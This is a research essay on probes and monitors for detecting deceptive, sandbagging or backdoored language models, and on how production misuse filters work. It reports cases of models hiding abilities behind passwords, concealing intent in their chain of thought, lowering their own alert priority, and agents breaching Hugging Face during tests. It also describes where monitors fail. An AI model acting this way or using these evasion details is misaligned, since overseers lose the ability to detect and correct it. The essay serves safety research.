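Role-play makes labelling harder still. In the insider trading scenario, the model plays a bot called Alpha with an elaborate persona, so it might regard the manager as a character in a story. Smith and colleagues also examined prompts from MASK, a popular test of honesty. In one, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer described the agent's ramrod-straight posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. When the researchers asked Gemini who would probably send prompts like these, it often guessed that the sender was an AI safety researcher.

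A prompt can also change what a model believes. Researchers often ask a question neutrally, ask it again under pressure, and count a changed answer as a lie. But when Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, they found that convincing it otherwise was very hard. If Gemini had come to believe the prompt, it was not lying when it called itself Qwen.

They considered several ways around the problem. Researchers could look for any statement that the model believes to be false, whatever the motive, but they would still have to establish what the model believes. They could rely on the model's written reasoning, which sometimes states an intention to deceive. This gives clear labels for current models, but a detector tested only on such cases might recognise only deception that the model has already put into words. Researchers could also train a belief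 into the model, but they would then have to check that the training worked.

That check often fails, according to *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers found that many models trained to lie may not hold the beliefs they supposedly contradict, which makes both the earlier successes and failures of lie detectors hard to interpret. They built 13 models whose written reasoning showed the hidden belief, and the activation probes they tried did poorly on these models.

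Hopkins and colleagues found that the labels can be unreliable. They first labelled about 200,000 examples with simple rules, such as whether a model changed its answer under pressure. When GPT-5 reviewed the candidates with full information about each case, about a quarter of the labels changed. Many apparent cases of flattery were probably random variation, since a hint that the user favours one answer sometimes moved the model towards the other.

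Deception outside the laboratory would be better evidence, but the models involved are often closed to outsiders. EleutherAI made this point after competing in a 19-team lie-detection contest in July 2026. The leading AI companies have reported deceptive behaviour in their own models, but independent researchers need models whose internals they can inspect and that they can afford to run.

### Models that hide what they can do

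In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested how well investigators could use a deception probe without knowing which models were hiding their abilities. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five language models. It planted a tendency in two of them to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless. The red team also gave some models odd habits to confuse the investigators, known as the blue team.

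The blue team trained its probes much as Apollo had, telling each model to pretend to be an honest or dishonest character and then supplying a true or false statement. The probes gave clearly raised scores on one sandbagging model, Cedar, across many tests. No other model showed such a robust pattern. Later analysis confirmed that Cedar's scores fell when the researchers gave it the password, even after accounting for whether its answers were correct.

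But the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them. It relied mostly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, and it classified only one of the five models correctly, missing Cedar and accusing all three harmless models. Once the rules allowed training, the team fine-tuned Cedar on a single correct answer from each test. Cedar's performance jumped, and the team identified it.

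The probes' scores were sometimes misleading. The red team had trained two models to use double negatives and repeat multiple-choice options, and both habits set off the probes. On Oak, the other sandbagging model, the probes did not give higher scores when the model was hiding its ability. A third model looked suspicious only because the blue team had compared it with too small a sample of normal chat. Even on Cedar, the probes often indicated more deception when the model played noughts and crosses well than when it blundered on purpose. The researchers could later use the password to tell which of these signals to believe, but a real investigator would not have it.

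Cedar and Oak had not learned to evade a probe. But *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that a model trained with a lie detector can learn to evade it instead of becoming honest.

### Falsehoods from a developer's own training

The strongest results so far on lies that no experimenter planted come from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, a much larger and more varied collection than earlier studies had used. They looked for *knowing falsehoods*, meaning statements that the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive.

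Nearly all the training examples were falsehoods a reader could spot from the transcript, such as an assistant misreporting the result of a search it had just run. The researchers then tested the probes on falsehoods a reader could identify only by knowing what the model believed. They inferred that the model believed a fact if it gave the true answer once they removed some pressure to say otherwise, or if its training had required it to learn that fact.

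To score a response, they ask the model a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" They fill in "Yes" as its answer and record the probe's score, do the same with "No", and subtract the second score from the first. This removes a bias that affects both answers equally. For example, if an unusual topic adds 3 to every score, scores that would be 5 and 1 on an ordinary topic become 8 and 4, but the difference is still 4.

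One test used politically sensitive questions that models developed in China often answer falsely. These false answers came from the models' ordinary training, not from the experimenters. Claude Haiku 4.5, which doesn't share this censorship, judged the responses. All the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. However, the test included only responses that Haiku rated almost certainly deceptive or almost certainly truthful. A deployed monitor would also have to handle evasive and half-true answers.

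In another test, the researchers chose exam questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint that pointed to a different answer. When the model followed the hint, they counted its answer as a knowing falsehood. Their most elaborate probe detected these falsehoods nearly perfectly in versions of Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters or more, and so did a much simpler method, which compared how likely the model was to say it had been truthful with how likely it was to deny it. Asking Anthropic's sleeper agent about its intentions had worked no better than chance, so its deception was harder to detect by questioning than that of these models.

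These results are much better than those of Hopkins and colleagues, who found that more varied training data didn't help with new kinds of lie. At FAR.AI, performance on agents with secret side tasks was still improving at about 153,000 training examples. Hopkins and colleagues used about 5,000 examples per training run and asked their detectors to report on themselves, so the difference could come from the amount of data or the method.

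Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. The same denial would be honest from a model without the goal, so a transcript of the denial alone can't show whether it is a lie. The probes reached AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the models, much better than Cooney and colleagues had obtained. Comparing the likelihoods of admission and denial did about as well on the typical model, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues had kept only lies that a monitor could recognise from the model's written reasoning, then removed that reasoning before running the probes. The test therefore doesn't cover models that deceive without first reasoning about it in words.

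The eighth model steers business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs, but behaves normally with customers on a free plan. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to users identified in the prompt as business customers, at a 2% false alarm rate, but only 2% of those to users identified as being on the free plan. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona for free users, one that may "believe" it has no hidden goal.

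They give a similar explanation for their weakest result, an AUROC of 0.63 on a model trained to do badly at mathematics. Here they have some evidence, because the score rose to 0.93 once the prompt included an example of the hidden behaviour. But if researchers can explain any missed lie by saying that the model believed it, no miss counts against the probe. Ramana Kumar had made much the same complaint about ARC's use of the word "knows". The explanation would also be little help to someone inspecting the Bird Labs model through a free account, who would get almost no warning of what it does to business customers.

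## What laboratories run on deployed models

The probes that laboratories have built for their products are meant to detect dangerous requests from users, such as requests for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, rather than deception by a model, which was the target of the research probes described so far. OpenAI relies on other language models to monitor what a model writes and does for misbehaviour.

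### Google's probes for cyberattacks

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes research that informed the probes Google has deployed on Gemini. The research probes read activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes a prompt, and predict whether the user is asking for help with a cyberattack. The published error rates are for these probes, and the deployed versions may do better or worse.

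The probes learn from labelled examples of attacks and harmless prompts. Cybersecurity specialists collected the attacks and harmless questions that resemble them, such as how hackers carried out a well-known breach. Other harmless examples came from ordinary use of Google's products. The researchers also generated conversations that become malicious only after several messages, and similar ones that stay harmless.

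Long prompts caused the most trouble. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, so a user can hide a short attack in a huge amount of harmless code. A simple linear probe scores each token and averages the results. Suppose the 100 tokens of an attack score 10 each and 900,000 tokens of code score −1 each. The average is almost exactly −1, the same as for the code alone, so the probe misses the attack. Taking the highest score instead would catch it, but a single stray 10 would also cause the probe to flag a harmless prompt. One probe of this kind flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

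The researchers chose a probe that averages the scores in every run of ten tokens and takes the highest average. A run with one score of 10 and nine of −1 averages 0.1, while a run of ten attack tokens that each score 10 averages 10. The real version gives some tokens in each run more weight than others. The table compares this probe with the simple probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt as text.

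| Type of prompt | Simple average | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short security questions that resemble attacks | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Long coding prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks buried in long code | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
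| Attacks spread over several messages | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The chosen probe is roughly as accurate overall as Gemini 2.5 Flash and costs less than a ten-thousandth as much, because Gemini has already computed the activations. It also handles long prompts without having trained on any. Training on them would have cost 22 times as much.

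To set the alarm threshold, the researchers counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. When they raised this to fifty times, false alarms on ordinary prompts fell from 0.7% to 0.2%, but the share of short attacks the probe missed rose from 9% to 17%. Disguised attacks remain a problem at either setting. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

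### Filters that pass suspicious cases to a second check

Anthropic's first filters against jailbreaks were separate language models that read the conversation. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), they added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and raised the share of conversations it refused by 0.38 percentage points. The newer system, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, relies mainly on a linear probe. The system protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 from jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

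A probe takes far less compute than a separate model. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the researchers estimate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running even a small separate model needs about 8 billion.

Anthropic trains the probe on synthetic exchanges between a user and an assistant, each labeled for whether it contains harmful content. The label covers the whole exchange, but the probe has to score the answer while the model is still writing it. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless chemistry question, and only one goes on to discuss making a nerve agent. Standard training would push the probe to estimate a 50% chance of harm throughout the shared opening. Anthropic instead gives the most weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely harmful, so the probe can score the opening as harmless without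 penalty. Anthropic also averages the scores over 16 tokens during training, so one odd word is less likely to cause an alarm.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The final verdict combines both scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic that began in December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The false refusal rate was at most 0.05%, since some of the flagged requests may have been attacks. The rate could be much higher among scientists, because the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

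The new system needs 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation of filters. It also judges each answer together with the question. Attackers had beaten the earlier filters by telling the model to disguise its answers, for example by calling dangerous chemicals food flavourings. In about 1,700 hours of attacks on the new system, testers found one serious weakness, but no single jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions.

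OpenAI introduced a similar arrangement with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra and kept it for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), "activation classifiers" check for signs that the model is about to produce harmful content. If they find any, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. A false alarm at the first stage therefore only delays the answer briefly. OpenAI trains the classifiers separately for each model, because activation patterns differ between models, and applies the system only to higher-risk uses. It reports the performance of its misuse filters as a whole, not how often the activation classifiers raise false alarms.

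### No anomaly detector of ARC's kind

None of these three systems is an anomaly detector of the kind ARC proposed. The two papers and the system card don't describe one in use either, though a laboratory could run one without publishing it. Google and Anthropic train their probes to separate harmless examples from labelled harmful ones, whereas ARC's overseer would have only the harmless examples. OpenAI's classifiers also look for types of harm that its policies list in advance.

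This is a sensible choice for misuse, because developers know which answers they want to block, and an anomaly detector would probably flag the many unusual but harmless requests in product traffic.

Misuse is also an easier problem than ARC's in two ways. First, a user who wants help with a cyberattack can change the prompt but can't directly control the activations, whereas ARC worried that the model itself might be deceptive. Second, a misuse filter can miss some cases and still be useful, whereas ARC wanted an alarm on the first bad case. OpenAI, for example, is less concerned about a single dangerous answer getting past one layer of its biological and chemical safeguards, because it thinks an attacker would need tailored help over many steps.

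### Reading what the model writes

OpenAI relies heavily on *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts, to oversee the model itself. In *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), OpenAI reported that a second language model could read this reasoning and catch misbehaviour, such as subverting the tests in a coding task. When OpenAI penalised the model for writing down its intent to misbehave, the model hid that intent and most of the misbehaviour continued.

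OpenAI expanded this monitoring after July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during internal cybersecurity tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI on 27 June and that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails on its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe, which suggests that the agents were running without them. OpenAI said it was putting significantly more computing power into reading chains of thought so that it could intervene sooner.

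With Astra, OpenAI extended the monitoring to its customers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the monitoring covers all external use in which the model works with tools. The monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions along with the rest of the conversation. It can pause or end the conversation if, for example, the model makes a destructive change that the user didn't ask for. But the monitor runs alongside the model without approving each action first, so harm can occur before it intervenes.

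OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra tends to write shorter reasoning, which more often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. It is better at controlling what it writes in that reasoning, too. In one test, OpenAI asked it a history question and told it to think about anything else. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning, then gave the right answer. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 61% of the time, compared with 16% for Sol.

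Astra can also do more than Sol without writing any reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute estimated Astra's time horizon on competition mathematics problems without written reasoning at about 31 minutes, compared with about 4 minutes for Sol, but warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

Fortune (2026) reported that a new design lets part of Astra's reasoning happen outside natural language. It also reported that OpenAI researchers said the outlet that first described the design had caused undue alarm. OpenAI is fairly confident that the design does not explain Astra's greater control over its written reasoning.

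In another test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy server. When OpenAI also mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, Astra wrote much less of it, and some successful attacks contained no written reasoning. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every attack.

Seeing the actions helps much less with sandbagging, because a deliberate wrong answer looks like an honest mistake. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate wrong answers, but nearly all of Sol's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitor, which also saw the answers, caught almost none from either model. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. This test is the closest of OpenAI's tests to ARC's problem of identical outputs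 with different causes.

These results come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to misbehave or to evade the monitor. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke rules less often than Sol. Astra also seems unable to hide long reasoning. When OpenAI asked it to solve difficult mathematics problems secretly while writing software, a monitor with access to everything always detected it. So a plan that needs a lot of thought would probably still be visible.

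OpenAI already uses activations to look for misuse. To look for misalignment, it still relies on what the model writes and does, but it says it is investigating alternatives to reading the chain of thought, including monitoring based on activations.

### One defection in a million

Like Apollo's deception probe, any of these monitors would raise mostly false alarms if the behaviour it looked for were very rare. Suppose a model defects on one prompt in a million, and a detector catches 99% of defections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts. If $p$ is the share of prompts that lead to defection, $c$ the share of defections caught and $f$ the false alarm rate, then the number of false alarms for each true one is

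$$\frac{f(1-p)}{c\,p}=\frac{0.01\times 0.999999}{0.99\times 0.000001}\approx 10{,}100.$$

Raising the catch rate to 100% would barely change this number. Only a lower false alarm rate would help much, and even the 0.2% that Google reached on ordinary prompts would leave about 2,000 false alarms for each true alarm.

A filter that uses little compute, followed by a check that uses more, can do far better. Suppose the check catches 95% of the defections that reach it and wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless prompts. The table shows the results for 100 million prompts, 100 of which lead to defection.

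| Method | Prompts the expensive check reads | Defections caught | False alarms | False alarms per true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap filter alone | None | 99 | 1,000,000 | 10,100 |
| Expensive check alone | 100 million | 95 | 100,000 | 1,050 |
| Filter, then check | 1 million | 94 | 1,000 | 11 |

Using the filter to decide which prompts get the expensive check produces about a hundredth of the false alarms of running that check on every prompt. It also uses about a hundredth of the compute, if the filter itself uses almost none. It misses slightly more defections, because the expensive check never runs on prompts the filter doesn't flag. A developer can reduce those misses by lowering the filter's threshold so that it escalates more prompts, as Anthropic does, escalating 5.5% of its traffic.

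The calculation assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. If their mistakes tend to overlap, so that the check wrongly confirms one in ten of the harmless prompts the filter wrongly flags, the figure in the last row rises from 11 false alarms per true one to more than 1,000. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and their separate classifier agreed less closely than the scores of two separate classifiers, which may be why the probe and the classifier worked so well together.

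In Google's combination, the probe decides the clear positives and clear negatives and sends only the uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With about 8% of prompts going to Flash, the pair made fewer errors than either alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Flash can't correct the probe when it is confidently wrong, because those prompts are never sent to Flash.

Even an excellent two-stage system may not be good enough for rare defections. If a defection monitor flagged 0.05% of traffic, the same share as Anthropic's filter, it would raise 500 alarms per million prompts, and at most one would be real. Küsters similarly argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that detecting misbehaviour in one record is different from raising useful alerts across millions.

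The highest severity level in OpenAI's monitor is for behaviour that seems to be part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI says every alarm at that level so far has been either false or part of an artificial test. The company also ranks alarms by priority and pages its security team only for the most urgent. This saves people's time, but in sabotage tests Astra sometimes kept its actions from receiving the top priority.

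A second check must also be able to detect what the first one found. A reader can usually tell whether a flagged conversation is about making a nerve agent, but not whether a model gave a wrong answer on purpose.

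## Who influenced whom

ARC proposed mechanistic anomaly detection in November 2022. Citations show that ARC influenced Redwood and EleutherAI, but there is much less evidence that it influenced Anthropic, which published its defection probe 17 months after the proposal.

### What each group cites

In Redwood's paper, Roger and colleagues say that ARC's 2021 report inspired their vault dataset. In EleutherAI's 2025 paper, Johnston and colleagues cite Christiano's 2022 post for MAD, compare their trusted set with Redwood's, and credit Anthropic's defection probe with inspiring their misconception probe.

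That last citation shows an idea passing from a laboratory to a nonprofit, which had also happened earlier. In April 2022, seven months before ARC's proposal, Anthropic published a paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, in which it used outlier detection to reject harmful or unusual requests. Both of EleutherAI's teams later tried a version of Anthropic's outlier score and found that it did worse than ordinary Mahalanobis distance. Anthropic had also found that anomalies were easier to detect with larger models. Johnston and colleagues wondered whether the opposite might be true, since their detectors did worse on Llama, the more capable of their two models.

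The Anthropic post on defection probes cites Redwood's tampering paper, EleutherAI's quirky models, and a Redwood proposal called coup probes. Its main text mentions neither ARC nor mechanistic anomaly detection. The post cites the tampering paper only as an example of linear probes in safety research and does not use Redwood's trusted and untrusted sets.

Anthropic added the citation of the quirky-models paper to its post's related-work section after publication, when a reader pointed out that Mallen and colleagues had already run a similar experiment with similar results. One of the Anthropic researchers replied that they had not personally known of the paper and apologised for the oversight.

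This citation therefore suggests that two groups had the same idea within a few months of each other, and it is poor evidence that EleutherAI inspired the defection probe. Both groups looked for a difference between what a model represents and how it behaves, without training the probe on examples of the bad behaviour. A colleague of the researcher who replied may still have known about the paper. The added passage is the only part of the post's main text that uses ARC's phrase "eliciting latent knowledge".

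One sentence in Anthropic's post comes very close to ARC's proposal. The researchers hoped that "deceptive and non-deceptive routes to generating similar model outputs" would produce different activations, and MAD depends on much the same hope. But anyone worried about a model that hides its aims might think of looking inside it, so the resemblance doesn't show that Anthropic got the idea from ARC.

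### Coup probes

The closest precursor in purpose was Redwood's *Coup probes trained off-policy* (Roger, 2023), which proposed training a linear probe to detect whether an AI was currently attempting something catastrophic, such as a takeover. Developers have no real takeover attempts to train on, so people would write examples. These are "off-policy" because the AI would be unlikely to produce them itself.

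The probe might learn to recognise takeover attempts written by humans and miss real ones. Roger hoped that it would learn enough of the general concept to work anyway, and guessed that, at a 1% false alarm rate, it had about a 50% chance of catching the first real attempt.

The experiment used advice about theft as a substitute for a takeover. Roger trained a probe on a middle layer of Meta's Llama 2 7B, using 43 answers containing such advice and 1,000 ordinary examples. The probe detected all 46 new examples in the same format at a 1% false alarm rate. It also detected advice rewritten as a story and advice the model gave after a jailbreak. It did worst on French translations, probably because the model was bad at French.

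Anthropic explains that a coup probe for the coding sleeper agent would learn from human-written examples of insecure code, whereas its own defection probe learns from answers to a general question. The researchers thought the general approach might be more robust but had not tested this on models that became deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour. A commenter who disclosed a connection to Redwood later called Anthropic's technique different from coup probes and less promising.

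The mathematics of the two methods is almost the same, however. Roger used logistic regression, a standard way to fit a linear classifier, with a strong penalty on large weights. Let $\bar h_+$ and $\bar h_-$ be the average activations for the dangerous and ordinary examples, $w$ the probe's weights and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. If the two groups are the same size and the penalty keeps the weights small, training minimises approximately

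$$2\log 2-\tfrac12\,w\cdot(\bar h_+-\bar h_-)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

The minimum is at $w=(\bar h_+-\bar h_-)/4\lambda$, so the probe points from one average towards the other, as Anthropic's does. Anyone who fits a standard classifier with a strong penalty gets nearly this formula, so the similarity is weak evidence of borrowing.

Roger also suggested running the probe on everything an AI does, then using its scores to choose which actions get an expensive review. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI now use a similar method to detect misuse. Redwood described it first, but the labs could easily have thought of it themselves, since using a cheap test to decide who gets an expensive one is common in medicine and elsewhere.

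### What came from academic research

Linear probes predate all of this work. Anthropic traces them to research on image models and describes its own method as closely related to "linear artificial tomography", a technique from *representation engineering*. Researchers using this approach look for directions in a model's activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and sometimes change the activations along them. To find these directions, they give the model contrasting prompts and compare the resulting activations, much as Anthropic did with its two dialogues.

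People disagreed about how new the technique was. One commenter on Roger's post thought it was ordinary probing with paired examples. Andy Zou, who led the representation engineering paper, replied that the technique often uses no labels. Anthropic labeled its two answers, so its version is closer to ordinary probing.

ARC also borrowed from academic work. In the Alignment Research Center post that proposed MAD, Christiano says he first came across attack detection in papers by Denain and Steinhardt and by Du, Jia and Song, and suspects the problem is older. He thought his main addition was a reason for people worried about catastrophic AI to care about it. He also expected many groups to work on similar problems, "most of them for reasons unrelated to ARC". Later work on the same problem therefore doesn't necessarily show ARC's influence.

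EleutherAI took the question from ARC but most of its detectors from elsewhere, as Johnston and colleagues acknowledge:

- Their Mahalanobis detector is a version of one that Subedar and colleagues published in 2019. It looked for training data that an attacker had altered to plant a backdoor in an image model.
- Quantum entropy adapts a backdoor defence that Hayase and colleagues published in 2021. The original assumed that anomalies were rare and that the defender had no trusted data. EleutherAI's tests assumed the opposite on both points.
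- The local outlier factor comes from a paper that Breunig and colleagues published in a database journal in 2000.
- Another detector compares how likely a new example is under a bell curve fitted to the trusted data and under one fitted to the test data. A 2023 backdoor defence by Pan and colleagues loosely inspired it.

Pan and colleagues, who are academic researchers, built a defence to stop attackers from corrupting training data. Jenner noticed that it resembles one of ARC's strategies, which is to search for an explanation that covers the trusted data but fails on the new input.

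EleutherAI's main technical innovation was to apply attribution patching, a method from interpretability research, to anomaly detection. Johnston and colleagues believe nobody had done this before.

University researchers have since taken up ARC's formulation of the problem. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) credit Christiano and Xu with the idea. They say that few people have worked on MAD, although many have worked on backdoor detection. Their method avoids using activations because earlier studies had shown that attackers can make harmful behaviour produce normal-looking activations.

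The researchers make many copies of the model, each with slightly different weights. They record each copy's loss on the trusted examples and on a new input, treating the original model's answer to the new input as correct. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, damage to that mechanism should affect both, so their losses should rise and fall together.

Suppose three copies of the model have losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 on a trusted example. If their losses on a new input are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, the correlation is 1, and the new input looks normal. If the losses are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, the correlation is −0.5, which suggests that the model is using a different mechanism than on the trusted example. The real method combines the new input's correlations across all the trusted examples.

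Keenan and colleagues report AUROCs of at least 0.98 on language models across several kinds of backdoor, including in models trained to hide the backdoor from activation-based detectors. Their method follows ARC's set-up closely, since it needs only the model and a small trusted dataset. But they tested it mostly on planted backdoors, because they had no reliable way to obtain models that had become deceptive on their own.

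### People, money and code

The people working on MAD outside the labs were a small, connected group. Jenner and Jean-Stanislas Denain both commented on a draft of Roger's post about coup probes, and Denain had co-written one of the two papers that Christiano credited. Mark Xu at ARC and Alex Mallen, who led EleutherAI's quirky-models paper, commented on Jenner's own 2024 case for experiments. EleutherAI built on Jenner's code library, and Redwood published its datasets and code for anyone to use.

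An Open Philanthropy grant for interpretability research funded Johnston and Belrose, two of the three researchers on EleutherAI's 2025 paper. The grant helps explain how EleutherAI could afford the work, but not where its ideas came from.

The clearest move from a nonprofit to Anthropic was from MIRI, which studies the theory of AI alignment, rather than from ARC. According to AXRP, Evan Hubinger, who worked on both the sleeper agents and the probes, was previously a research fellow at MIRI. There he worked on *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the 2019 paper that gave deceptive alignment its name. ARC hoped that MAD would catch deceptive alignment, and Anthropic built its sleeper agents to imitate it, so some of what the two projects share could come from this earlier work.

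Redwood influenced one of Anthropic's experiments, but only after the probes were public. A reader called Ryan, apparently Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt, suggested how to test whether the sleeper agent would admit to being one if asked directly, and two of the Anthropic researchers ran essentially that test. Greenblatt had also come up with the original idea for coup probes.

### Adoption or independent discovery?

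The laboratories may have adopted ARC's problem in an easier form. For Anthropic, the best evidence is indirect. ARC inspired Redwood's datasets, and Anthropic's researchers cited two pieces of Redwood's work. They were also trying to catch a model whose harmful outputs might look normal.

The evidence better fits the other reading, that Anthropic reached a similar tool by its own route. Its researchers already had the sleeper agents and needed a way to detect when one was about to act. Representation engineering offered a method they described as closely related to theirs, and at least one of them didn't know about EleutherAI's similar experiment. They also left out the part of MAD most distinctive of ARC, a model of normal behaviour learned from trusted examples.

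Everything Anthropic's defection probe needed was available without ARC, so Anthropic could probably have built much the same detector if ARC had never proposed MAD. Citations can miss a great deal of influence, though. Researchers at Anthropic, Redwood and ARC discuss each other's work on the same online forums, and someone at Anthropic could have absorbed ARC's idea without thinking to cite it.

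Laboratories run filters on their products because they want to block harmful requests. OpenAI was already training small language models to classify harmful text when Roger wrote about coup probes in 2023. Reading the main model's activations does a similar job with much less computation, and that saving is enough to explain why a company would use the method.
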